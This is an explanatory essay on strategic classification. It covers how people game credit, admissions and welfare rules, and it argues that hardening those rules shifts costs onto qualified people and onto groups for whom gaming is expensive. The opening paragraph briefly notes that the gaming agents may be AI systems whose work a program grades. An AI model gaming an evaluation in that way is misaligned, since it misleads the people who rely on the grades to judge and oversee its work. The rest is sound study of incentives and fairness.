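# How evaluation rules that resist gaming burden honest agents

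## How rules are gamed and how their designers respond

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects know the rule and can spend effort or money to change what it measures. These subjects, called agents, are usually people, such as borrowers facing a bank's credit-score cut-off, but they can also be AI systems whose work a program grades. The institution that sets the rule wants it to identify agents who have a particular quality. Agents want to be accepted whether or not they have that quality, so some will try to improve the measurement instead of the quality.

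The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school rather well, so an admissions formula that counted books would work until parents learned of it and bought books they didn't read. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which gave the field its basic model, uses this example. Buying the books is gaming, which means changing the measured features without changing the quality they are supposed to indicate. Gaming need not break any rule, and not every response to a rule is gaming. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) contrasts a student who switches schools to get a better class rank with one who spends more time studying. Studying makes the second student a better candidate. The usual name for what gaming does to a rule is Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure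 once it becomes a target.

Gaming sometimes shows up in a chart of the scores. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) studied the score that Colombia used to decide which households qualified for welfare programmes. When local officials obtained the formula behind the score, a sharp jump in the number of households appeared exactly at the eligibility threshold, and the jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. This was corruption by officials, not applicants, but it is relevant here because the scores changed without any change in the households' circumstances.

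Designers can often respond to gaming only by changing the rule itself. In 2007 credit-repair firms were promising to raise people's scores by getting them listed as authorised users on the card accounts of consumers with high scores, a practice known as "piggybacking". The American credit-scoring company Fair Isaac announced that its next formula, FICO 08, would ignore authorised users. About 35% of credit files contained at least one, according to American Banker's *Fair Isaac To Keep Authorized Card Account Users In FICO 08*, and lenders soon pointed out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act required them to support such accounts, above all for spouses. Fair Isaac could not easily single out spouses, because lenders generally reported authorised users without marking which ones were married to the account holder (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010). The company, now called FICO, dropped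 the plan and said it had instead found a way to reduce the effect of deliberate tampering while spouses and other genuine users kept the benefit of their shared credit history.

The abandoned plan is close to what theory usually prescribes. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) points out that in existing models, designers can only reduce the weight of a feature that predicts well but is easy to fake, or drop it, which hurts the honest applicants it would have helped. The paper proposes letting institutions audit what applicants claim. When a rule uses a single score, there is no feature to drop, so the designer's natural response is to raise the threshold.

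### A bar that moves from 50 to 60

Suppose a rule accepts any score of 50 or more. Before any gaming, the score measures quality exactly, so applicants at 50 or above merit acceptance and the rest do not. Each applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses 0.1 for each point added by gaming. An applicant will then add up to 10 points, since with an eleventh the loss would exceed the gain.

With the threshold at 50, everyone whose true score is between 40 and 49 games up to 50 and is accepted. These are false positives, applicants who should have been rejected. The designer can predict this and raises the threshold to 60. An applicant with a true score of 49 can then reach only 59 and is rejected, while one with a true score of 50 can just reach 60. That applicant breaks even, and the example assumes that people who break even choose to game the rule. The rule again accepts only the people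 it should, and all of them, so a designer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to change it further.

But suppose three applicants, Ada, Ben and Cora, each have a true score of 55. Under the old threshold, all three would have got in without doing anything.

Ada faces the ordinary cost of gaming. The 5 extra points she needs cost her 0.5. She gets in, but her net gain from acceptance falls from 1 to 0.5.

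Each point would cost Ben 0.3, perhaps because he has less money for coaching or less time to spare. The 5 points he needs would cost 1.5, which is more than acceptance is worth to him, so he does not try and is rejected.

Cora could game the rule as easily as Ada, but she won't, so the rule rejects her too. Her reasons don't affect the result, since someone with scruples and someone who had never heard of the new threshold would both score 55 and be rejected. Ben's and Cora's rejections are false negatives, meaning that both should have been accepted.

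From here on, unless the text says otherwise, an "honest" agent is one who merits acceptance on true quality. Ada, Ben and Cora are all honest in this wide sense. In a narrower sense, an honest agent also refuses to game, and only Cora qualifies. Ada padded her score, but she counts as honest in the wide sense because she deserved her place before she padded anything. The new threshold would have shut her out if she had not. Many real people are in her position. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, note that creditworthy Americans routinely open credit lines only to improve their scores.

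### The basic model

Hardt and colleagues turned this kind of story into a game between two players, an institution called Jury and an agent called Contestant. It runs as follows:

1. Jury publishes a rule f, which accepts some sets of features and rejects others.
2. Contestant, who has features x and knows the rule, may change them to x′ at a cost of c(x, x′).
3. Jury applies f to the changed features, and the decision counts as correct if it matches what Contestant deserved on the original ones.

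The third step builds in the assumption that all movement is gaming, because nothing Contestant does can alter what Contestant deserves.

The cost function c assigns a cost, not necessarily in money, to changing any set of features into any other. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) use it to cover everything that affects how much effort a change takes. Their running example is the SAT, the American college admissions test, where preparation courses can raise a student's score without making the student any readier for college.

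Contestant's best response is the choice of x′ that makes f(x′) − c(x, x′) as large as possible, where f equals 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. In practice this comes down to a short calculation. An agent whom the rule already accepts stays put. Any other agent finds the cheapest set of features that the rule would accept, moves there if the price is below 1, and otherwise does nothing. (Hardt and colleagues label the two outcomes +1 and −1, which makes acceptance worth 2. Hu and colleagues, who use 1, note that the choice is only a matter of scale.)

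In what economists call a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds. Here the institution commits to a rule and cannot adjust it after the applications arrive. But it can work out in advance how applicants would best respond to each rule it might publish, and count the errors in the resulting decisions. The threshold with the fewest errors is the Stackelberg threshold, which is 60 in the example. Hardt and colleagues count false positives and false negatives as equally bad. Hu and colleagues let the institution set a separate penalty for each, which is more realistic for, say, a lender who loses more on a default than on turning away a good customer.

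*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) points out that the best-response model makes an odd prediction. Agents either move exactly to the threshold or do not move at all, so scores should pile up at the threshold and leave an empty stretch just below it. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the cut-offs, because teachers pushed students' scores over them while grading, and the jump disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. But the distribution of American credit scores from 2003 is smooth at 620, a cut-off lenders commonly used for their best loan rates. The model seems to fit people who know the rule precisely and can set the score themselves, like the teachers in New York and the officials in Colombia, but it describes ordinary applicants much less accurately.

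It also leaves out people like Cora, who never change their features. Most of the literature assumes that every agent can respond strategically, as Podimata notes. Jagadeesan and colleagues add a group of agents who can't, and they find that even a small group of this kind destabilizes a rule that an institution keeps refitting to the latest data. In the 50-to-60 example, once the threshold is at 60, the applicants with Ada's costs have either moved up to 60 or stayed below 50. The only applicants left with scores in the fifties are those like Cora, all of whom deserve to get in. A designer looking at that data would bring the threshold back down to 50. Applicants in the forties would then start gaming again, and the threshold would have to rise. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that in a one-score setting like this one, the threshold never settles and keeps moving between the level that would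 be best if nobody gamed and a higher one.

### What the model gave institutions

The main result of Hardt and colleagues favors the institution and holds for what they call separable costs. In the simplest case, each set of features is assigned a number, and the cost of moving from one set to another is the second number minus the first, or zero if the second is lower. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 more books.

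Under such costs, the institution needs to know only an applicant's price tag. Anyone can move for free between two sets of features with the same price tag, so a rule that told them apart would achieve nothing. The institution therefore only has to choose a cut-off price tag. The algorithm takes a sample of people whose true quality is known, finds the cut-off that would sort them best if nobody gamed, and publishes that cut-off plus the value of acceptance. In the example, a score of 50 has a price tag of 5. Adding the gain of 1 from acceptance gives 6, the price tag of a score of 60.

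With enough examples, this rule's accuracy gets arbitrarily close to the best any rule could achieve against agents who best-respond. That best rule may still be a poor one if the informative features are also easy to change, as with the unread books. The guarantee also doesn't hold for all cost functions. Hardt and colleagues show that without some structure in the costs, even getting near the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a very widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still starts from both the definition of the game and this hardness result.

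Hardt and colleagues also tried the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They roughly estimated how much changing each of 15 features would burden a spammer. Removing a link, for instance, defeats much of the purpose of the message, whereas adding words takes almost no effort. They deliberately gave the algorithm a somewhat inaccurate version of these estimates, and it still beat a standard classifier once the simulated spammers did even a small amount of gaming.

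That robustness has limits, because the method depends on knowing how far agents can move. Suppose the designer in the example believes that applicants can add 10 points when they can add only 5. The threshold of 60 then shuts out everyone with a true score from 50 to 54. If they can add 15, everyone from 45 to 49 gets in. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that the errors can be far worse when a rule weighs several features. For any two different cost functions of the kind they study, however similar, there is some population on which a rule that makes no errors under the first does no better than a coin toss under the second. That population is constructed as a worst case, and the Apontador data were evidently less difficult. But they find that a small mistake about costs can also do serious damage in a more ordinary population,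 with two bell-shaped groups and many features.

All of these results concern the institution's errors. The model includes the agents' costs only to predict what the agents will do. When Ada incurs a cost of 0.5 for a place that used to be free, the institution still records a correct decision. Milli and colleagues object that work in this tradition looked only at the institution's side, and they measure the burden a stricter rule places on people who deserve to pass it. Hu and colleagues, writing independently for the same conference, address a different omission. The original model gives everybody the same cost function, so it cannot represent an applicant like Ben, who deserves acceptance but whose cost of gaming is three times his neighbour's.

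## Why a more accurate rule costs qualified agents more

In the 50-to-60 example, the true score determined who deserved a place. Lenders and admissions offices have only features that indicate how likely an applicant is to repay or graduate, and some people with unpromising features would have done well. Milli and colleagues include this uncertainty in their basic model. They prove that, under certain conditions on the cost of gaming, any rule that is more accurate than one designed without gaming in mind also raises the cost of acceptance for qualified people.

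### Likelihoods, costs and burden

Each agent has features x and is either qualified (y = 1) or not (y = 0). Qualified agents are honest in the wide sense, whether or not they are willing to game. The institution cannot see y and at best knows the outcome likelihood ℓ(x), the probability that someone with features x is qualified. If 70 of every 100 borrowers with a certain credit history repay, everyone with that history has a likelihood of 0.7.

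If nobody gamed the rule, an institution that weighed both kinds of error equally would do best to accept everyone whose likelihood of being qualified is at least 0.5, the naive threshold.

Milli and colleagues then assume that the cost of gaming is "outcome monotonic", which involves three conditions:

- Moving to features with the same or a lower likelihood costs nothing.
- Reaching a given likelihood costs more for agents who start further below it.
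- From a given starting point, a higher likelihood costs more to reach than a lower one.

The intuition is that paying back loans is harder than going bankrupt. It follows that the cost of a move depends only on the likelihoods at its start and end. Two applicants with a likelihood of 0.4, one with a short credit history and the other with missed payments, face the same cost to reach 0.6, whichever features they change. This is a strong assumption, and later work drops it.

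An agent's individual burden is the lowest cost at which that agent could get accepted, which is zero for anyone whom the rule already accepts. The social burden of a rule f is the average of this cost over qualified agents:

B₊(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1 | y = 1 ]

Milli and colleagues leave out costs to unqualified agents because acceptance can hurt those agents, as when a borrower takes a loan and defaults on it.

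### Any rule comes down to a threshold

Suppose a lender accepts some applicants at a likelihood of 0.55 but requires 0.8 from the self-employed. Under outcome-monotonic costs, the higher requirement makes no difference. An applicant at 0.4 who wants a loan has no reason to climb to 0.8 when some set of features at 0.55 is enough, and a self-employed applicant at 0.7 can move down to those same features at no cost. Only the lowest likelihood an institution accepts affects the result, so this rule has the same accuracy and social burden as a plain threshold of 0.55.

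### Why accuracy and burden rise together

Once there are only thresholds to compare, the main result (Theorem 3.1 in the paper) has a short proof.

At the naive threshold, agents whose likelihood of being qualified is a little below 0.5 game their way up to it and get in. Each of them is more likely to be unqualified than qualified, so rejecting them would reduce the institution's mistakes. Raising the threshold slightly puts it out of reach of the lowest of these agents, which improves accuracy. Accuracy keeps improving up to the Stackelberg threshold, where the lowest agent who can still reach it has an original likelihood of exactly 0.5. Above that threshold, the institution starts to reject agents who are more likely than not to be qualified, and accuracy falls. Lowering the threshold below 0.5 doesn't help either, since that only lets in more agents with likelihoods under 0.5.

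Burden never falls as the threshold rises, because a higher threshold never has a lower cost to reach. If two thresholds differ in accuracy, the lower one must accept somebody whom the higher one rejects. That person would incur a greater cost to meet the higher threshold, and has some chance of being qualified because the theorem assumes that no likelihood is exactly zero. The higher threshold therefore imposes a strictly greater burden.

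Any threshold more accurate than 0.5 is therefore higher than 0.5 and burdens agents more. Going above the Stackelberg threshold lowers the institution's accuracy and increases the burden on agents further, so neither side has a reason to want it. This leaves the interval from the naive threshold to the Stackelberg threshold. Milli and colleagues observe that most earlier work had used only the two endpoints.

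### A worked example

Suppose likelihoods are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that half of all agents are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and gaming costs 4 times the distance moved. No agent will move up more than 0.25, so a threshold of t accepts everyone whose original likelihood is at least t − 0.25.

With the naive threshold of 0.5, everyone who starts at 0.25 or above gets in, and the institution classifies 68.75% of agents correctly, compared with 75% if there were no gaming. Raising the threshold to 0.75 keeps out everyone who started below 0.5 and brings accuracy back to 75%.

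Qualified agents are more common at high likelihoods, with density 2ℓ at likelihood ℓ. A qualified agent at ℓ, below the threshold t, needs 4(t − ℓ) to reach it. The burden is the integral of 2ℓ · 4(t − ℓ) from ℓ = 0 to t, which is 4t³/3.

| Threshold | Accuracy | Social burden | Qualified agents who pass unchanged | Qualified agents who pass by gaming | Qualified agents turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
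| 0.5 (naive) | 68.75% | 0.167 | 75% | 18.75% | 6.25% |
| 0.6 | 72.75% | 0.288 | 64% | 23.75% | 12.25% |
| 0.625 | 73.4% | 0.326 | 60.9% | 25% | 14.1% |
| 0.75 (Stackelberg) | 75% | 0.563 | 43.75% | 31.25% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 72.75% | 0.972 | 19% | 38.75% | 42.25% |

Moving from the naive threshold to the Stackelberg threshold raises accuracy by 6.25 percentage points, but it also more than triples the burden and quadruples the share of qualified agents turned away. Agents who are honest in the narrow sense that they refuse to game are accepted only if they meet the threshold without changing anything. The share of qualified agents in this group who are accepted falls from three quarters under the naive rule to less than half under the Stackelberg rule.

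In the institution's defence, the Stackelberg threshold of 0.75 leads to the same decisions as a threshold of 0.5 would if nobody gamed. The 25% of qualified agents it turns away have unpromising features, and gaming had been getting most of them in. However, qualified agents between 0.5 and 0.75 would get in without any burden if nobody gamed, but now they bear an average burden of about 0.47 each.

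The table also shows that burden does not rise in proportion to accuracy. Raising the threshold to 0.6 achieves 64% of the available accuracy gain with about 31% of the added burden. Raising it further to 0.75 adds only 2.25 points of accuracy but over two thirds of the added burden. The last agents excluded as the threshold rises have likelihoods just under 0.5, so rejecting them is correct barely more often than a coin toss would be. This will be true in most populations, not just evenly spread ones.

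Setting the threshold too high is even worse, since a threshold of 0.9 is no more accurate than 0.6 and imposes more than three times the burden. An institution could easily make this mistake by overestimating how much agents can raise their scores.

### Thresholds between the two ends

Milli and colleagues think that the right threshold will usually lie somewhere inside the interval and depend on the setting. When an organisation distributes aid after a disaster, the people who qualify are those in need, who may find it very hard to change their features, so a high threshold is cruel. But the organisation's resources are limited, and a low threshold wastes them on people who game the rule. Agents sometimes need time to learn how a rule works. Self-published romance authors, for instance, traded advice in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. In such cases, the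 institution could start at the naive threshold and raise it gradually.

Milli and colleagues also argue from game theory that the Stackelberg threshold depends on the institution's commitment to it. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each side's choice is the best response to the other's, so an institution that looked at the features after gaming would have no reason to change its threshold.

In the worked example, the agents who game all end up exactly at the threshold t. Their true likelihoods range from t − 0.25 to t, with an average of t − 0.125. The institution is willing to accept them only if that average is at least 0.5, so the threshold must be at least 0.625. At the naive threshold of 0.5, the average is 0.375, and the institution would rather reject them all. If the threshold is above 0.75, some agents with likelihoods over 0.5 remain below it, and the institution can see that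 it should accept them. The Nash thresholds therefore run from 0.625 to 0.75.

Milli and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever the cost function is continuous and every likelihood occurs in the population. The Nash thresholds form an interval whose upper end is the Stackelberg threshold, so every other Nash threshold imposes less burden. In this example, the lowest Nash threshold, 0.625, achieves 75% of the accuracy gain with about 40% of the added burden.

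This argument for leniency is fragile, though, because it depends on every agent responding. Jagadeesan and colleagues found in the one-score setting that no threshold is stable once some agents refuse to game. The arithmetic in the table is a better reason to choose a threshold like 0.6, and an institution that cares about burden can commit to 0.6 as easily as to 0.75.

### Counting costs that nobody would pay

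Social burden includes costs that some qualified agents would never incur. At a threshold of 0.75, a qualified agent with a likelihood of 0.05 adds 2.8 to the total before averaging, although acceptance is worth only 1 to that agent. In an earlier draft, Milli and colleagues say that the measure combines the costs agents incur to be accepted with a "hypothetical cost" that keeps others out.

Social burden combines what accepted qualified agents spend with what rejected ones would have had to spend to be accepted, and this affects the size of the increase. In the example, qualified agents' average actual spending rises from 0.083 at the naive threshold to 0.146 at the Stackelberg threshold, where social burden is 0.563. Nearly three quarters of that burden is therefore never spent, but the agents who account for it still lose their place. If each of them counts as losing 1, the value of acceptance,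 the average loss among qualified agents rises by 0.25 between the two thresholds, from 0.146 to 0.396, while social burden rises by 0.396.

So the more cautious measure also gives an increase, but a smaller one. The direction is the same in general. Milli and colleagues report that their theorem still holds if they replace burden with the average utility of qualified agents, which is the value of acceptance to those who get it minus what they spend. They prefer burden because utility is meaningful only if agents respond optimally, and they doubt that agents do. Their results about the difference in burden between groups depend more on which measure is used.

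### Agents who respond imperfectly

The doubt is reasonable. Yelp, for example, rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, so a few fake reviews help a restaurant most when it is just below a rounding point. But Jagadeesan and colleagues cite research that found no significant jump in the number of restaurants at those points.

Imperfect responses do not change the burden of a given threshold, since burden measures how much acceptance would require of agents, whether or not they respond. But they do change how much accuracy the institution gains by raising the threshold. Suppose that half the agents in the worked example never respond, and that willingness to game is unrelated to being qualified. The most accurate threshold is then 0.625, with a burden of 0.326. The naive threshold and the old Stackelberg threshold of 0.75 are equally accurate, at 71.9%. An institution that assumed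 perfect gaming and moved from the naive threshold to 0.75 would therefore more than triple the burden without improving accuracy.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a more general version of this. They consider a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, whose main requirement is that nobody puts more into gaming than acceptance is worth to them. Within this class, the standard assumption that agents respond perfectly leads the institution to choose the rule with the greatest social burden. In the example, the requirement means that nobody who started below 0.5 can get past 0.75, so the institution never has a reason to set the threshold higher than that and may have good reason to set it lower. In a variant where agents aim at the threshold with some random error, the best threshold is strictly lower than the standard one.

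If people game less skilfully than the model predicts, raising the threshold somewhat above 0.5 still improves accuracy and still increases the burden on qualified agents. But the Stackelberg threshold is then too strict, even for an institution that cares only about accuracy.

### When effort makes agents better

One objection is that a higher bar makes people try harder, and that the extra effort has some benefit if part of it goes into real improvement. Milli and colleagues agree that the burden on people who were already qualified may be acceptable where a rule leads unqualified people to become qualified.

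*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies whether a rule leads agents to put effort into the activities the evaluator wants to encourage. Each agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide among several activities. In the paper's classroom example, a teacher grades a test and homework. A student can cheat on the test, copy homework answers from the internet, or study, which helps with both.

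Say an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. Studying is the slower way to raise either grade alone. But to match one hour of study on both, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. A teacher who balances the two grades properly can therefore get the student to spend all the available time studying. If an hour of study added only 1 point to each, cheating and copying would match it in 40 minutes total, and no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could make the student study.

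Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a rule that rewards better features can induce the desired activities only if the agent cannot swap them for others that achieve at least as much with less effort. When no such swap is possible, some weighted sum of the features will induce the desired activities.

This result depends on the weight given to each feature, not on the pass mark. If the course had only the test, cheating would earn 3 points an hour and studying 2, so raising the pass mark would just make the student cheat for longer. The result doesn't transfer directly to pass-or-fail rules because, as *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) points out, Kleinberg and Raghavan's agents always push their score as high as they can, whereas agents who face a classifier are trying to pass it.

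Even if all effort went into genuine improvement, a higher bar would not necessarily produce more of it. In the worked example, suppose that an agent who climbs to 0.6 becomes 60% likely to repay. Agents between 0.25 and 0.5 improve when the threshold is 0.5, and those between 0.5 and 0.75 improve when it is 0.75. The two groups are equally large and climb equally far, so the qualified share of the population rises by about 3 percentage points in both cases. The higher bar shifts the improvement to people who were already better placed, and the burden on those who were qualified from the start is still 0.563. Total improvement would increase in a population with more people just below the higher bar and fall in one with fewer.

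The 2025 paper *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* describes a simulation with a better outcome, in which populations of users and institutions adapt to each other over time. Unqualified users can either fake or improve. Once moderately strict institutions can detect faking, unqualified users switch to improving, qualified users don't need to adapt, and the burden on users ends up low after a temporary rise. However, the moderate institutions achieve this by distinguishing faking from improvement, without raising the standard users must meet. The strictest institutions in the model reject both qualified users who don't adapt and unqualified users who have improved.

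The objection holds for rules that reward improvement more than gaming. It is much weaker for a rule that only raises the threshold, because the easiest way to pass a low threshold is usually also the easiest way to pass a high one.

### When features do not fit on one scale

The theorem depends most on the assumption that every change of features is a move up or down a single scale of likelihood. Consider a lender who can look at either tax returns or a credit score. Every creditworthy applicant has good tax returns, and forging them would cost more than a loan is worth. Creditworthy applicants have a credit score of 50 and the others have 45, raising a score costs 0.1 per point, and a loan is worth 1.

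If the lender relies on the score, it must set the bar above 55 to keep out uncreditworthy applicants. With the bar at 56, every creditworthy applicant has to spend 0.6. If the lender relies on the tax returns, creditworthy applicants spend nothing. Neither rule makes errors. Outcome-monotonic costs exclude this situation because they make every move between equally promising sets of features free, whereas here a creditworthy applicant has to spend 0.6 on a change that doesn't make them more creditworthy.

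A similar pattern appears in real data. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) trained a series of rules on credit-card spending records with simulated gaming, giving increasing weight to social burden alongside accuracy. A small weight reduced the burden considerably with little or no loss of accuracy. Several rules were about equally accurate, so a designer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to choose the one with the lowest burden.

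Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, find a case in which accuracy rises and the burden falls. In their model, agents know only that the rule will be one of several candidates, and they change their features only if they can satisfy every candidate. On artificial data with two features, the best single public rule was 88.4% accurate, and all its errors were rejections of qualified agents. With three candidate rules, accuracy rose to 99.2% and the burden was lower. This is partly because each rule is a straight line, and three lines can enclose a region that fits the qualified agents more closely than one side of a single line does.

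So with several features, a more accurate rule does not always impose more burden. But if an institution keeps its rule and makes it stricter, so that it accepts only some of the sets of features it accepted before, meeting the rule cannot become easier for anyone. This holds however hard it is for agents to change their features. Designers may therefore escape the trade-off by redesigning a rule, but not by just tightening it.

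Gaming can also do lasting damage to the accuracy of more flexible rules. Linear rules add up weighted features and compare the sum with a threshold. If the effort of gaming is the ordinary distance between two sets of features, shifting the threshold is known to recover all the accuracy lost to gaming. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) shows that this may be impossible with non-linear rules, such as neural networks. Suppose that only people in a narrow middle band of some feature deserve acceptance, with undeserving people close by on both sides. Any point that people in the band can reach is also within reach of neighbours on at least one side, so no rule can admit the band alone. In the paper's worst-case populations, the best achievable accuracy falls from 100% to what an institution would get by giving everyone the same answer.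 Hardening can then burden qualified agents without restoring the accuracy that was supposed to justify it.

### Neural networks on credit data

Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025) encountered this burden in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* while working on how to predict agents' responses to a rule. A designer needs these predictions to harden the rule, but for a neural network there is no formula for the best response. An existing method moves simulated agents step by step towards higher scores, but it moved some further than necessary and left others in place who could have benefited from moving. Geary and colleagues instead search directly for the change that gets an agent accepted with the least effort, and discard it if the effort outweighs the benefit of acceptance. In a test with a linear rule, for which the best response is known, their method reproduced that response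 exactly.

They then trained networks on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset for predicting which borrowers will run into financial distress. An ordinary network was right about 73.59% of people when nobody gamed and 50.00% when the simulated agents gamed as well as they could. Training against the new method raised accuracy under gaming by 4.3 points, to 54.33%, but lowered accuracy on people who had changed nothing by 11.1 points, to 62.49%. If agents who game and agents who don't are otherwise alike, the network trained this way is more accurate than the ordinary one only when more than about 72% of agents game.

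Nor did hardening discourage gaming. The share of people who could profitably game their way in went up, from 61% to 70%.

These accuracy figures do not separate qualified people whom the network rejects from unqualified people whom it accepts. The distinction is clearer in a smaller experiment on artificial data, where the hardened network did badly on agents who did not game. Once everyone gamed, it accepted all the qualified agents and rejected some of the unqualified ones. Some qualified agents therefore had to game to be accepted.

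Geary and colleagues write that people who might never have thought of gaming "have no option but to attempt to manipulate the classifier" or risk a wrong decision, which can put them under financial strain. They cite Milli and colleagues as an example of work on the problem and conclude that "an adequate resolution has yet to be found".

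## Why the burden falls on those who find gaming expensive

Most of the results so far assume that a given change of features costs everyone the same, which leaves out applicants like Ben. Hu and colleagues built a model in which costs differ between people. An institution in this model that publishes a single rule usually cannot avoid mistakes, even if it knows exactly what gaming costs each person, and its mistakes always favour the people for whom gaming costs less.

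### Two groups and one rule

The model has an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B. Any given improvement in measured features is at least as hard for members of B as for members of A. The institution must judge both groups by the same rule, since few institutions can set different standards for different groups, especially groups defined by a legally protected trait such as race.

Members of B may pay more for the same coaching, find the same price a greater hardship, or value acceptance less. Each of these limits how far they are willing to raise their scores, which is all the model assumes. The assumption could fail, though, because a poor student with far more to gain from a college place than a rich one might be willing to give up more to get it.

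Suppose that true quality is evenly spread between 0 and 1 in both groups, that the score measures it exactly before any gaming, and that everyone whose quality is 0.5 or above deserves acceptance. To be accepted, members of A are willing to add up to 0.4 to their scores by gaming, while members of B are willing to add only up to 0.2.

If only group A applied, a threshold of 0.9 would sort it perfectly, because an A member with a true score of 0.5 can just reach 0.9 and anyone lower falls short. If only group B applied, the perfect threshold would be 0.7. In general, a group's perfect threshold is the highest score worth reaching for someone who only just merits acceptance. If c(x) is the group's cost curve, so that moving from x to y costs c(y) − c(x), and τ is the true score needed to merit acceptance, then the perfect threshold σ satisfies c(σ) − c(τ) = 1, where 1 is the value of acceptance.

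When both groups apply, no single threshold suits them both:

- At 0.9, the rule makes no mistakes about A. But members of B need a true score of 0.7 to reach it, so it rejects those between 0.5 and 0.7, who are 40% of B's qualified members.
- At 0.7, the rule makes no mistakes about B. But members of A can now reach it from 0.3, so it accepts 40% of A's unqualified members.
- At 0.8, it makes some mistakes of each kind. An A member with a true score of 0.45 gets in, and a B member with a true score of 0.55 does not.

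The institution will choose a threshold from 0.7 to 0.9, however it weighs false positives against false negatives. At 0.7 every qualified applicant in either group gets in, so a lower threshold would only admit more unqualified people. At 0.9 no unqualified applicant gets in, so a higher threshold would only shut out more qualified ones. All the institution's false positives will therefore be members of A, and all its false negatives will be members of B.

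Hu and colleagues prove this for any cost curves that rise with the score, as long as B's costs are higher than A's. The result also covers tests that understate B's merit, so that B's members qualify at a lower score than A's. If B's members qualified from 0.4 upwards, their perfect threshold would be 0.6, and a threshold of 0.9 would reject half of those who qualify.

The guarantee of Hardt and colleagues also fails here, because it relied on every set of features having one cost, and here the same score has a different cost for each group. More data would not help, because the institution in the model already knows both groups' costs and true thresholds but is not allowed to treat the groups differently.

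People who are honest in the narrow sense that they refuse to game are an extreme case of group B. They add nothing to their scores, so their perfect threshold is 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 rejects 40% of the qualified people among them, and a threshold of 0.9 rejects 80%.

### Which end of the range the institution picks

In the example, if the two groups are equally large, every threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 produces the same number of mistakes. Raising the threshold by 0.01 within this range excludes a small number of A's unqualified members and the same number of B's qualified ones. An institution that minds both errors equally has no reason to prefer one of these thresholds over another, so small changes in the assumptions determine which one it chooses.

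Group size can give an institution a reason to choose the higher threshold. If B makes up a fifth of applicants, a threshold of 0.7 misclassifies 16% of all applicants, while 0.9 misclassifies only 4%. An institution that cares only about accuracy will then choose 0.9, which puts all the mistakes on the minority. A lender that minds false positives more than false negatives also has a reason to choose 0.9, even if the groups are equal in size.

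The shape of the cost curves matters too. The example assumes that each point costs the same wherever an applicant starts, but each point might cost more than the last. This seems plausible for exams, where the final few marks are usually the hardest to gain. With cost curves of 2x² for A and 4x² for B, the perfect thresholds are about 0.87 for A and 0.71 for B. Low scores are now easy to raise, so at 0.71 even A members who start from zero can get in, and the rule accepts every unqualified member of A. At 0.87 it accepts none of them but rejects about 41% of B's qualified members. The institution chooses 0.87 because it produces fewer mistakes.

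If each point costs less than the last, perhaps because most of the cost is in getting started, the institution chooses B's perfect threshold instead. Hu and colleagues prove both results for groups of equal size with evenly spread scores, where B's costs are a fixed multiple of A's and the institution weighs both errors equally. Costs probably often rise steeply near the top, and when they do, even an institution that weighs both errors equally moves towards the threshold that is perfect for the advantaged group.

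### Several features

Some real rules do use a single score. Hu and colleagues mention Australia, Brazil and China, where one exam result often decides university admission. But most rules combine several features, and some features are easier to game than others. A student can take a course to improve an SAT score but can't change last year's grades. Milli and colleagues' model leaves out this difference because it lets people move freely between equally promising sets of features.

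Hu and colleagues handle several features by assuming that each has a linear cost, meaning that every extra point on it costs the same. An applicant judged on a weighted sum of features will then put all the effort into whichever feature raises the sum most for its cost. Suppose the rule adds a test score to a rating for activities. At a cost equal to the value of acceptance, a member of A could add 0.4 to the test score or 0.3 to the rating, and a member of B could add 0.2 or 0.1. Both will choose the test, so A can raise the total by 0.4 and B by 0.2, as in the one-score example. The institution could sort either group on its own perfectly by keeping the true weights and raising the bar by that group's maximum gain.

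The mistakes follow the same pattern as before. If a rule rejects some qualified members of A, the institution could extend it to also accept anything that A's perfect rule accepts. All qualified members of A would then get in. No unqualified member of A can satisfy A's perfect rule, and neither can any unqualified member of B, because members of B find every feature at least as expensive to change as members of A do. The extension removes mistakes without adding any, so the original rule was a poor choice. Hu and colleagues use a similar argument against rules that accept unqualified members of B.

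This proof assumes that B has no advantage on any feature. So it does not cover a case where rich applicants can buy coaching cheaply but poor ones find it easier to improve something else that the rule rewards.

### The social gap when costs differ

These results count mistakes, so they leave out the cost to applicants who are accepted. Milli and colleagues include it by comparing the two groups' social burden, which is the average cost qualified people would have to bear to be accepted. The social gap is B's burden minus A's. They worry about a large gap because qualified people may decide not to apply, and those who get in may keep paying afterwards, for example through student loans.

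The simplest source of a gap is a difference in costs. Suppose the qualified members of both groups have the same spread of features, but every change costs members of B k times as much. For each qualified member of A there is then a counterpart in B whose cheapest way in costs k times as much. B's burden is therefore k times A's, and

social gap = (k − 1) × burden on A.

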